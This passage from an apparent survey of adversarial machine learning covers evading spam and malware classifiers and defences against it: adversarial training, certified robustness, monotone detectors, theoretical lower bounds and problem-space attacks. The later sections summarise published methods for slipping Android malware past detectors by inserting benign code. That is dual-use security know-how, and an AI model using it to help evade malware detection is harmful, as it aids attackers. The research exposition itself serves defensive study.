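Suppose the spammer first disguises messages by adding "meeting" and "thesis". Retraining raises the weights of both words, so the spammer switches to others. In Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game, the filter trained only on the latest mail, so the two words then became useful to the spammer again. Here the first disguised messages stay in the training data, and a classifier that gave "thesis" its old negative weight would misclassify them. Each round adds more disguised messages that later classifiers have to classify correctly.

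When the procedure stops, the training loss is an upper bound on the final classifier's adversarial risk. The last round produced no new attacks, so the training data already contains every attack on that classifier. The training loss therefore includes the loss on those attacked inputs, plus the losses on the unaltered malicious inputs and on older attacks. Losses are never negative, so removing these extra terms cannot increase the total, and what remains is the classifier's adversarial risk. This means the training loss is also an upper bound on the lowest adversarial risk any classifier could achieve.

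The bound can be loose. If the original and three attacked versions of a message have losses of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the last is the attack on the final classifier, training uses their sum, 0.6, while the adversarial risk is 0.3. Teo and colleagues' algorithm also keeps a list of altered examples, but it counts only the worst version of each input. It can therefore solve the actual worst-case problem if the loss is convex and the attack program always finds the most damaging change.

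The guarantee has several conditions:

- The procedure has to stop by itself. It must if there are finitely many possible attacks, and in the experiments that met this condition it took between 5 and 20 rounds.
- The builder may only add attacks. Removing old ones, or reducing their weight to restore the original balance of spam and legitimate mail, breaks the proof.
- The attack program has to return the attack that the real attacker would use. An attacker who finds a better one is outside the bound.
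- That attack has to be unique. In the toy filter, five different pairs of changes get the original message through at the same cost.

Finding the best attack is NP-hard in many models, so Li and colleagues mostly used a local search. The search picks a feature at random, changes it if that helps the attacker, and continues until it makes almost no progress. They repeated it from several random starting points. If the repeated search misses the best attack with probability p, the bound on the number of errors rises by about p times the number of malicious examples, plus an allowance for chance. In their tests, a few restarts brought p close to zero.

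On Enron mail with 30 yes-or-no features, retraining did nearly as well as the integer program and took far less time. With 2,000 word frequencies, attacks badly damaged ordinary logistic regression and support vector machines when the penalty for changing features was low, while the retrained versions performed about equally well at every penalty level. Without retraining, a neural network looked much more robust than logistic regression or a support vector machine. Part of that difference may come from a weaker attack, as in Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiment, because a local search can get stuck on a neural network in ways it cannot on a linear classifier. Retraining did little harm to accuracy on unaltered inputs.

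### The same game with pixels

A year later the method became standard for image classifiers in a somewhat different form. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out to solve

minimise over θ: the average of [max over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y)]

where θ is the network's weights and S is the set of permitted changes. This is Globerson and Roweis's zero-sum game with pixels as features and an L∞ ball as the attack set. Unlike the spammer, the attacker can alter every image, whatever its class.

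For a neural network, neither half of the problem is convex, and no formula gives the worst change. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD follows the gradient in small steps, as Biggio and colleagues' attack did, but it starts at a random point in the ball and moves every pixel by the same amount at each step. They train the network by computing such an attack for each batch of images, adjusting the weights slightly to lower the loss on the attacked images, and then discarding those images.

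Accuracy depends heavily on the number of steps in the attack. The table gives the percentage of images that their larger network classified correctly on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Trained on | Unaltered images | One-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered images | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
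| one-step attacks | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| seven-step attacks | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The network in the second row classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones. A one-step attack produces such a narrow range of changes that the network had learned to recognise them, which did not protect it against attacks that take more steps.

On MNIST digits the results were much better, with 98.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 89.3% under the strongest attack tried. One reason is that the trained network's first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each of these cut off pixel values below some level, which removes small changes to dark pixels. This suits images that are almost entirely black and white, but not photographs. When the researchers built these features into a network by hand, without training on attacks, PGD fooled it on every test image.

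### Which way to adjust the weights

The training step treats the attack as fixed, even though changing the weights also changes the best attack. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, justifies this when the worst change δ* to the input x is unique and the loss is smooth in the weights. Under those conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at x + δ*.

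The toy filter shows why. Suppose the spammer can add one word to the original message. The best choice is "thesis", which has a weight of −2.5, while "meeting" has a weight of −1.5. If the weights change slightly, "thesis" is still the best choice, so the worst-case score changes by exactly as much as the score of the message with "thesis" added. This holds only for small changes. If the builder retrains fully against "thesis" and its weight rises above −1.5, the spammer switches to "meeting". Full retraining against the latest attack can therefore oscillate where small steps would not. For linear classifiers, Balcan and colleagues avoid this problem by including the formula for the worst change in the training objective, and they prove that the resulting classifier gives no weight to features an attacker can reverse.

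Mądry and colleagues went further than Danskin and stated that the gradient at any worst change, unique or not, gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a one-line counterexample. Let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is equally bad. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1, training lowers θ, and the worst-case loss rises. Mądry and colleagues had shown that the loss rises in the direction of the gradient and inferred that it falls in the opposite direction, but when there are several worst changes it can rise in both directions.

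In that example 0 is already the best value of θ, so the mistake would matter much only if ties were common. Near-ties do seem to be common in real networks, since Cevher reports that attacks on the same image from different starting points end far apart with similar losses. Latorre and colleagues' remedy combines the gradients from several attacks on each input. On CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster early in training for networks with smooth components. Ordinary PGD training still worked better for networks of the usual design, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

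A search that stops short of the worst change causes a different failure. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) illustrates it with a loss of the form max(θx′, 0)², where the attacker picks x′ between −1 and 1. At θ = 1, the worst choice is x′ = 1, which gives a loss of 1, so training would reduce θ. But the loss is 0 for every x′ below 0. If the search gets stuck there, the gradient for θ is also 0 and training stops, although the worst-case loss is still 1.

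Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that PGD finds only local maxima. They argued that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller attack set, so training still makes progress against that set. They ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of five images, and no run ended with a much higher loss than the others for that image. This is good evidence about attacks that follow the gradient, but it doesn't rule out worse changes that such attacks cannot reach.

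### Two players with different losses

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to the loss used in adversarial training. The builder wants to minimize the zero-one loss and the attacker wants to maximize it, so their game is zero-sum. Gradient methods cannot work with the zero-one loss, so training replaces it with a smooth upper bound, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. This replacement is sound for the builder, because lowering the bound limits the number of errors, but not for the attacker, who can raise the bound without causing any error.

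An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can choose an attack that fails over one that succeeds. For example, with ten classes, one attack might leave the correct class with a probability of 11%, another class with 9% and the remaining eight with 10% each. A second attack might give the correct class 49% and one wrong class 51%. Only the second causes an error, but the first has the higher cross-entropy, at 2.2 compared with 0.7.

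This example needs at least three classes. With two, lowering the probability of the correct class always raises that of the wrong class, so if any change causes an error, the one with the highest cross-entropy does. The objection is therefore much weaker for a filter that only separates spam from legitimate mail.

Robey and colleagues give the attacker a different objective. For each wrong class j, it searches for the change that maximises

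score of class j − score of the correct class

and then uses the change with the largest result. If this is positive, the network makes an error, and if even the true maximum is not, no permitted change can cause one. The builder goes on minimising the cross-entropy on the attacked images. The players now optimise different quantities, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The reason is unlike Brückner and Scheffer's, whose spammer wants something other than errors. Here the players' interests are still opposed, and only the quantities they compute differ.

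They call the attack BETA, for "best targeted attack", and trained networks on it. The table below gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the best point in training and at the end. Accuracy under attack is the lowest across the five attacks they tried. MART is an earlier variant of adversarial training.

| Training | Unaltered, best point | Attacked, best point | Attacked, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 | 43.64 | 39.45 |
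| MART, 10 steps | 78.80 | 44.81 | 41.12 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

The methods perform similarly at their best, but by the end of training the PGD and MART networks have lost about four points and the BETA networks almost nothing. Robey and colleagues conclude that the wrong loss causes this decline. Their results fit that explanation but come from one type of network and one image dataset.

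When used to test trained networks, BETA came within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack, the combination of four attacks used by the RobustBench leaderboard, on nine highly ranked networks. BETA used 30 steps, while AutoAttack used 100 and several restarts. However, an older attack that also targets each wrong class did as well or very slightly better with 30 steps. Attack designers had apparently found the right objective by trial and error, and the theory explains why it works.

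In early 2024, the highest score among those nine networks was 70.69%. Mądry and colleagues had reported 45.8% in 2017, under a weaker attack. Most of the nine networks were much larger than theirs, and some were trained partly on synthetic images.

### What the training costs

In Mądry and colleagues' experiment, training on attacks lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%. Li and colleagues found much less harm, but their attacker changed only malicious inputs and incurred a penalty for each change. The harm is greatest in small networks. Some that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task without an attacker.

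Training on computed attacks also requires more computation. A seven-step attack takes seven gradient calculations before the one that adjusts the weights, so training needs about eight times as many as usual. BETA searches separately for each wrong class, so it needs about 90 gradient calculations with ten classes and ten steps. Single-step attacks need far fewer, but Cevher, Chrysos and colleagues (2024) describe how accuracy under attack can suddenly collapse when training with them, even to 0%.

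The decline late in PGD training is a form of overfitting. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2022) notes that a network can reach almost 100% accuracy on attacked versions of its training images and do far worse on attacked versions of new ones. Stopping early limits the decline but requires separate data to choose when to stop. In *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) found that for some kinds of visible change, training on attacks lowers accuracy under attack when data is scarce, although it helps when there is enough.

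The protection also depends on the attack set used in training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes adversarial training as working well in practice, "at least when evaluated against" the kind of change it was trained on. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept some resistance to changes limited by straight-line distance, but its accuracy fell sharply when the L∞ budget rose slightly above the 0.3 used in training. Li and Vorobeychik found retraining fairly tolerant of errors in the attacker's assumed costs. A builder who is unsure of the budget can train against a larger one, but the classifier will then make more mistakes on unaltered inputs.

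## Proving limits on every attack in a set (from 2018)

A network that withstands every attack its builder has tried may still fail against a better one. A certificate proves that no attack in a stated set can change one classifier's answer on one input. This gives a lower bound on the input's minimum evasion cost, while a successful attack gives an upper bound. Researchers have also proved limits that hold for every classifier, mainly by showing that an attacker can make a malicious input and an innocent one look the same.

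Linear classifiers already had certificates from the formula for the distance to the boundary, and tree ensembles from Kantchelian and colleagues' solver. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that exact methods for neural networks had not been shown to work beyond about 100,000 activations, the numbers that a network computes between input and output. Most certification methods are therefore conservative. They either prove that no attack exists or give no result, and they sometimes give no result when no attack exists.

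### Bounding a network's output

Each unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum ẑ of the previous layer's outputs, and the common ReLU unit then outputs z = max(0, ẑ). As the attacker varies the input within an L∞ ball, the network's final scores form a complicated, non-convex set. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) encloses this set in a larger convex one that is easier to search.

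Suppose a unit's sum must lie between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. Wong and Kolter let the unit's output be any z that satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and z ≤ u(ẑ − l)/(u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 3, a unit whose sum is 0 outputs 0, but the relaxation allows any output from 0 to 0.75. Units whose sums cannot change sign need no relaxation.

A linear program now finds the smallest possible gap between the correct class's score and another class's score. If the gap is positive for every other class, no permitted change causes an error. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the program may have found a combination of unit outputs that no real input produces.

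Solving a linear program of this size for every image would take too long, so Wong and Kolter use its dual, as Globerson and Roweis did for deletions. Any feasible solution of the dual gives a valid lower bound on the gap, and one backward pass through a slightly modified network computes one. Repeating the calculation layer by layer gives l and u. They can also use the bound to train the network, which minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Training on PGD attacks minimises only a lower bound, because a better attack might exist.

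The table gives error rates in percent on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and phone-sensor records of human activity. The L∞ budget was 0.1 for the images and 0.05 for the sensor records.

| Data | Training | No attack | PGD attack | Certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits | ordinary | 1.07 | 81.68 | 100 |
| digits | on the bound | 1.80 | 4.11 | 5.82 |
| clothing | ordinary | 9.36 | 81.85 | 100 |
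| clothing | on the bound | 21.73 | 31.63 | 34.53 |
| activity | ordinary | 4.95 | 63.82 | 81.56 |
| activity | on the bound | 7.80 | 21.52 | 21.90 |

The true worst-case error lies between the last two columns. For the digit network trained on the bound, no attack within the budget can raise the error above 5.82%. This training slightly increased the error on unaltered digits, but more than doubled it on unaltered clothing images. The digit budget was only a third of the 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used. Training took about five hours, between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as usual.

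A builder can also use these certificates on new inputs without knowing the correct label. If an incoming image has a certificate, the classifier gives the same answer for every image within the budget, including the original if someone has altered it. Setting aside all images without certificates therefore catches every attack within the budget that changes a correct answer, along with some unaltered images.

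For malware, the attack set has to be defined differently. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) defines it using a new measure of distance between PDF files, based on the tree of objects inside each file, and trains with verifiable bounds over that set. Earlier work had found that retraining on attacked files drastically increased false positives, and the paper keeps the permitted distance small to avoid this.

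### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, because it needs only the classifier's answers. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, and returns the most common answer. Suppose there are two classes and the original classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy with probability p. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change whose L2 size is below

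R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function.

The proof considers all classifiers that give the winning answer with probability p and identifies the one that a given change δ would hurt most. That classifier is linear, with its boundary perpendicular to δ. After the change, it gives the winning answer with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below R. Because the classifier being tested could be this one, p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

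The toy filter gives the original spam message a score of 3.5, and the L2 norm of its weights is 3.84. With σ = 0.5, the noise in the score has a standard deviation of 0.5 × 3.84 = 1.92, so the filter flags a noisy copy with probability Φ(3.5/1.92), or about 96.6%. The certified radius is 0.5 × (3.5/1.92) = 0.91, which is exactly the message's distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues prove that the two are equal for every linear classifier.

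For a neural network, the builder has to estimate p by sampling noisy copies, and certifying a large radius takes many copies. Even if all 100 copies get the same answer, the builder can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 93.3%, which gives a radius of 1.5σ. With 100,000 copies, the builder can certify at most about 3.8σ. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per image with 100,000 copies.

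They certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier that got 67% of unaltered images right. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. At a radius of 3, the certified share was 12%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%. A radius of 1 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. In practice, a classifier that votes over a limited number of copies abstains when the vote is close, and an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can still make it abstain often.

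L2 balls fit yes-or-no features as badly as L∞ balls do. Adding or removing one word moves a message an L2 distance of 1, so the toy message's certified radius of 0.91 doesn't cover any altered message a spammer could send.

### Classifiers that additions cannot fool

A monotone classifier's score never falls when a feature increases. If the classifier catches a malicious input, an attacker who can only add to that input cannot evade detection, no matter how much they add. The certificate therefore covers every malicious input the classifier catches, without requiring an attack budget.

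To make the toy filter monotone, the builder has to replace the negative weights of "meeting" and "thesis" with zero. The sales pitch then scores 3.5 no matter which innocent words the spammer adds. But the filter can no longer count "thesis" as evidence of innocence. The student's message about a thesis therefore scores 2, the same as spam that contains only "free", so the builder has to block both or deliver both.

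The guarantee does not cover attacks that remove features. Microsoft explains that attackers can't evade a monotonic malware model by adding clean features and would have to remove malicious ones. Spelling "viagra" as "vi@gra" removes a malicious feature, so monotonicity alone would not stop it.

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) used more than a million programs to measure how much detection a monotonic classifier loses. At a false positive rate of 1%, their classifier detected 62% of malware, a drop of about 13% from an ordinary classifier that could use any feature. That loss is easier to justify if attackers often pad their files and padding gets most malware past the ordinary classifier.

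A neural network is monotone if all its weights are non-negative and the output of each unit never decreases as its input rises. In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) trained such networks on binary features, which made them fully resistant to attacks that only switch features on. He then loosened the restriction to recover accuracy.

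The guarantee is easy to lose by accident. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied the same restriction to MalConv, a network that reads a program's raw bytes. This was supposed to make it resist any bytes appended to a file, but later attacks succeeded. *Mal2GCN* (2021) traces the failure to MalConv's embedding layer, which converts each byte value into a list of numbers. Byte values have no natural order from innocent to malicious, so this step is not monotone even if all the numbers are non-negative. An appended byte replaces padding at the end of the file, and its numbers may be lower than the padding's, so the classifier as a whole was not monotone even though the weights after the embedding layer were non-negative.

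### Recent malware detectors with guarantees

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, consider the changes an attacker can make to a real program. If every such change leaves each feature the same or raises it, and the classifier is monotone, no sequence of these changes can turn a malicious verdict into an innocent one. Many common features don't meet this condition. For example, the share of a program's text made up of a particular byte falls when the attacker adds other text.

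They therefore picked 40 features by hand, such as the number of sections in a Windows program and the number of functions it imports. These are hard to reduce without the malware's source code. The guarantee does not cover attackers who have the source code, since they can remove imports.

The table compares these features with EMBER, a standard set of 2,381 features. Detection is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random innocent one (guessing gives 50%). Resistance is the share of 200 detected malware samples that the detector still caught after each of eight attacks on the actual programs.

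| Classifier | Features | Detection | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| boosted trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| monotone boosted trees | EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| boosted trees | 40 chosen | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| random forest | 40 chosen | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| monotone boosted trees | 40 chosen | 76.2% | 100% |

Only the model in the last row has a guarantee, and its detection rate is 16 points lower than that of ordinary boosted trees on the same features. Most of the resistance to these attacks evidently came from the choice of features. On EMBER, where attackers can lower many features, the monotone restriction reduced detection and did not help. Gimenez and colleagues prefer the random forest, which has no guarantee. However, each attack had only 60 seconds, so a resistance of 98.5% shows less than a proof would about an attacker with more time.

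They also proved a converse, that any detector that resists a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotone detector on suitably processed features. A builder who found the right features could therefore use a monotone detector without the loss of accuracy. One useful kind of processing is to add up features that attackers can exchange. If malware calls the function CreateFileEx in place of CreateFile, the total number of calls to the two functions stays the same. Li and Vorobeychik's merged classes of equivalent words work in the same way.

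Their second detector, ERDALT, learns such combinations from 1,033 examples of attacks. On EMBER it reached 93.0% detection and 96.0% resistance. Its robustness would be certified only if the examples included every way an attacker could change the features, so in practice it is supported by experiment rather than proof.

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) apply smoothing to EMBER features in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*. They divide the features into groups of about 50, set a fifth of the groups to zero at random, add Gaussian noise to a tenth of the remaining features, and take a vote over 50 such copies. Accuracy on unaltered files was 99.81%, compared with 99.75% for the ordinary classifier, so the method does not appear to reduce accuracy on those files.

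However, the certificate does not follow from the method. Giri and colleagues use the formula R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), whose proof requires Gaussian noise on every feature, but their method adds no noise to most features. For example, a classifier might look at one feature and flag a file if the value is above 0.95 or exactly 0. With σ = 0.3, it flags about 96.5% of the noisy copies of a file whose value is 1, and the formula gives a radius of 0.54. Lowering the value to 0.9 reduces the flagged share to about 23%, so a change of 0.1 reverses the vote.

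Giri and colleagues tested automatically rewritten malware, but the ordinary classifier already caught 99.80% of it. Smoothing made a large difference only when they also added random noise. They did not test an attack that searches for a weakness.

### Inputs that no classifier can separate

Some errors under attack are unavoidable. The spam message with "free" and "offer" and the student's message with "free" and "thesis" differ in two words. If an attacker can change one word in each, removing "offer" and "thesis" leaves both messages with only "free". A classifier will then give both the same label, so it will be wrong about one of them.

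Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned this observation into an exact formula for the lowest possible error. The formula comes from pairing malicious inputs with innocent ones whose attack sets overlap. Under attack, every classifier gets at least one input in each pair wrong, so if the two classes are equally likely and the pairs can account for a share m of each class, its error rate is at least m/2.

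Finding the largest possible m is a problem in optimal transport, the study of the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another. Here, moving probability from a malicious input to an innocent one costs 0 if their attack sets overlap and 1 if they don't. If C is the lowest total cost, then m = 1 − C and

lowest worst-case error = (1 − C)/2

Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier achieves this error if the builder can use any classifier. For a restricted family, such as linear classifiers, the formula gives only a lower bound on the error. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, found the same connection and worked out the best pairings for several one-dimensional distributions, including the normal and the uniform.

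For example, suppose a single feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in each class, with mean −2 for innocent inputs and +2 for malicious ones, and the classes are equally likely. Without an attack, the best threshold is 0, which misclassifies 2.3% of each class. An attacker who can move every input by up to 1 can shift the means to −1 and +1, and no classifier can then have an error rate below 15.9%.

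A spammer can change only the malicious inputs. Bhagoji and colleagues do not treat this case, but the same argument covers it. The means are then 3 apart, and the lowest error is the probability that a value is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

| Who can move by up to 1 | Best threshold | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 2.3% |
| both classes | 0 | 15.9% |
| malicious inputs only | −0.5 | 6.7% |

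Letting the attacker alter innocent inputs thus more than doubles the unavoidable error, and a builder who plans for that attacker will be too pessimistic about spam. Even preparing for the right attacker raises the error when there is no attack, from 2.3% with a threshold of 0 to 3.7% with a threshold of −0.5.

With many features, preparing for an attack can increase the error without an attack much more. Suppose one feature has means of −2 and +2 as before, and 100 further independent features have means of −0.2 and +0.2. A classifier that uses all 101 features can have an error of only 0.23% without an attack. An attacker who can move every feature of every input by 0.2 can make the 100 weak features useless, so the best classifier against this attack uses only the first feature. Its error is 3.6% under attack and 2.3% without one, and the latter is ten times the error possible with all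 the features.

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound for pairs of classes from three image collections, using 2,000 training images per class, and compared it with the errors of networks trained on PGD attacks. The gap between the networks' errors and the bound widened as the L2 budget grew, and beyond a certain budget training no longer converged. For L∞ attacks, the classes were so well separated that the bound was of little use. Overlap between the classes therefore cannot explain the errors on these images. But a sample of 2,000 images contains fewer close pairs than the full distribution, so the unavoidable error on new images could be higher than the calculated bound.

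### Learning from a limited sample

Even if a good classifier exists, the builder has to find it from a limited number of examples. The standard measure of difficulty for ordinary learning is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. The larger the VC dimension, the more examples the builder needs to be sure of getting close to the best classifier in the family.

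Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, defined an adversarial version of the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which a set of classifiers can produce every possible pattern of right and wrong answers. In their version, a classifier is wrong on an input if it mislabels any point in that input's attack set. The ordinary VC dimension of linear classifiers with d features is d + 1, and they proved that the adversarial version is also d + 1 when the attack sets are balls of any common norm. An attacker can therefore raise the lowest error a linear classifier can achieve, but the standard VC bound on the number of training examples needed stays the same.

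For other families, the VC dimension can change a great deal. Classifiers that label a single grid point positive and everything else negative have VC dimension 1, because none of them can label two points positive. If an attacker can move each of d coordinates by up to 1, a classifier becomes wrong on every negative input within reach of its positive point. Cullina and colleagues arrange d negative inputs so that, for any subset of them, some positive point is within reach of exactly that subset. The family can then produce all 2ᵈ patterns of error, so its adversarial VC dimension is at least d. They also show that an attacker can make the dimension smaller. All these results concern how much data the builder needs, not how long the computation takes.

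Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2021), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, studied yes-or-no features and an attacker who can flip up to ρ of them. They compare the classifier's answer with the true label of the altered input, whereas the worst-case loss uses the original label. For spam, the original label usually remains correct, because an advertisement is still spam after the attacker disguises it.

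They found that, without any assumption about the distribution of inputs, a single flip makes robust learning impossible for any nontrivial family of rules. Suppose "free" and "offer" always occur together in the training mail, and the true rule depends on only one of them. The builder can't learn which one from any amount of such mail. An attacker who removes "free" creates a message on which the two possible rules disagree, and the builder can only guess.

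If the inputs are spread more evenly, the answer depends on the attack budget. For example, a rule might label a message positive only if it contains all of 40 particular words. If each of n words appears independently in half of all messages, such a rule applies to about one message in a trillion, so the training data will almost certainly contain no example of it. The builder can't distinguish it from another rule with 40 different words. But roughly half of all messages already contain at least 20 of a rule's words, and an attacker with a budget of 20 can add the rest. Any label the classifier gives the completed messages is wrong under one of the two rules.

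Gourdeau and colleagues proved that a number of examples polynomial in n is enough to learn these rules robustly if the attacker's budget is at most proportional to log n, but not if the budget grows faster. Within that limit, rules short enough for the attacker to satisfy are also satisfied by some of the training examples. The positive result extends to lists of if-then tests on single features, and to distributions in which flipping one feature changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor. This condition excludes distributions in which two words always occur together.

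This limit doesn't apply to a builder who can choose messages and ask for their true labels, because the answers are enough to identify the rule exactly. Gourdeau and colleagues also construct problems that are easy to learn without an attacker but computationally hard to learn robustly, assuming that some ordinary learning problems are hard on average.

### When the game has an equilibrium

Dalvi and colleagues' existence theorem covers only games in which every possible edit costs the same, and Brückner and colleagues' uniqueness theorem requires smooth losses. The pairing argument applies to the zero-one loss and an attacker who can make any change in the attack set at no cost.

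With two classes and finitely many feature vectors, the game has a Nash equilibrium in which the classifier doesn't have to randomise. The attacker moves both inputs in every pair to a vector that their attack sets share, choosing at random between pairs when an input belongs to more than one. Every classifier then has an error of at least m/2. The builder uses the classifier that keeps the worst-case error at m/2, so neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

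In the one-feature example, the spammer lowers every malicious input by 1 and the builder sets the threshold at −0.5. This threshold is the best one against the shifted inputs, and no other attack on it does better than the shift.

Other researchers extended the result to continuous features. Meunier and colleagues proved in 2021 that if both players can randomise, the zero-sum game always has approximate equilibria, in which neither player can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by switching strategies. Pydi and Jog proved that for two classes, an exact equilibrium exists in which the classifier does not randomise. In 2022, Frank and Niles-Weed extended such theorems to the losses used in place of the zero-one loss in training.

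The equilibrium depends on edits carrying no penalty. About 93% of the malicious inputs start above 0.5, so a threshold of −0.5 catches them even after the shift, and another 0.6% would get through without it. If edits carry any penalty, the spammer leaves both groups alone and moves only the 6% between −0.5 and 0.5. That range then contains no malicious inputs, so the builder should label it innocent, and the spammer's best reply changes again. The four-word game is unstable for the same reason.

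Randomising can also help when edits carry no penalty, if there are more than two classes. Suppose a filter sorts mail into spam, newsletters and personal messages, and there is one equally likely message of each kind. The attacker can make any two messages look alike, but not all three. A fixed classifier has to choose one label for each pair's shared form. A message is safe only if both forms it can take are given its correct label, so at most one message is safe and the worst-case error is at least two thirds. A classifier that tosses a coin between the two possible labels each time reduces the worst-case error to one half.

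The builder may also need to randomise when only a few classifiers are available, as in Vorobeychik and Li's model, because the classifier from the pairing argument may not be one of them. In both cases, the attacker must choose its attack without knowing the outcome of the random draw. Otherwise, it faces a fixed classifier again.

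## Whether feature-space attacks stand in for real ones (from 2019)

Nearly all the training methods and certificates so far assume feature-space attacks, but real attackers edit emails, programs and documents. Training on feature-space attacks helps against real ones only if the two produce similar feature vectors. Several groups have tested this by training detectors on feature-space attacks and then attacking those detectors with working files.

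### From a feature vector back to a file

The classifier's software computes a feature vector φ(z) from an object z. An attacker who finds a vector that evades the classifier still has to build an object with that vector, which researchers call the inverse-mapping problem. Such an object may not exist. For example, no valid loan record has an instalment that contradicts its interest rate. Or the only such object may be useless to the attacker, like malware without its malicious code.

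An attacker can avoid this by editing the object first and then computing its vector, but one edit often changes several features. Suppose a spam message contains only "offer", which the toy filter scores at 1.5. Adding "thesis" to the feature vector lowers the score to −1. But the spammer has to put the word in a sentence, and a sentence such as "the thesis is free to download" also adds "free". The score is then 1, and the filter still flags the message.

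Features that describe a program's behaviour are even harder to control. Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tarallo* that the same malware can behave differently each time it runs, so one file can produce several feature vectors.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe a realizable attack as a sequence T of edits to an object z that meets four conditions:

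- The attacker can actually make the edits. Malware authors can usually add code to a program, for example, but removing code may break it.
- The altered object still does what the original did, according to some set of tests.
- A person who inspects the object would take it for an ordinary one.
- The edits survive any cleaning that happens before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs.

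If x is the original vector and δ is the change the attacker was aiming for, the altered object has the vector

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where η contains the side-effect features, which change only because the object has to meet the four conditions. In the spam example, δ adds "thesis" and η adds "free". Side effects can help or hinder the attacker, and for software there is generally no formula that predicts them.

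Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a realizable attack exists only if a feature-space attack does, provided that the feature-space attacker can make every change that real edits can produce. The converse also holds if the attacker can produce any permitted vector exactly, without side effects. Images come close to meeting this second condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently, but software doesn't.

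A builder who trains a detector against feature-space attacks relies on the first of these results, but its condition is easy to break. For instance, a budget of 20 changed features excludes a real edit that changes 50, so the detector could withstand every attack within the budget and still miss the altered file.

### When changing more features takes little more work

Pierazzi and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Drebin, an Android malware detector. Drebin is a linear support vector machine whose features record whether an app contains particular permissions, web addresses and code components. A hardened version, Sec-SVM, caps the size of every weight, much as Dekel and colleagues did, so that an attacker has to change more features. The cap reduced detection even without an attack. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, the ordinary detector caught 5,330 and Sec-SVM caught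 4,108.

The researchers then altered the detected apps by adding working code from harmless ones. Their attacker knew all the detector's weights, and they left out apps on which the editing software failed. Every remaining app evaded the detector that had caught it. Evading Sec-SVM required more feature changes, but the altered apps had much the same overall statistics as those that evaded the ordinary detector. Adding the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app.

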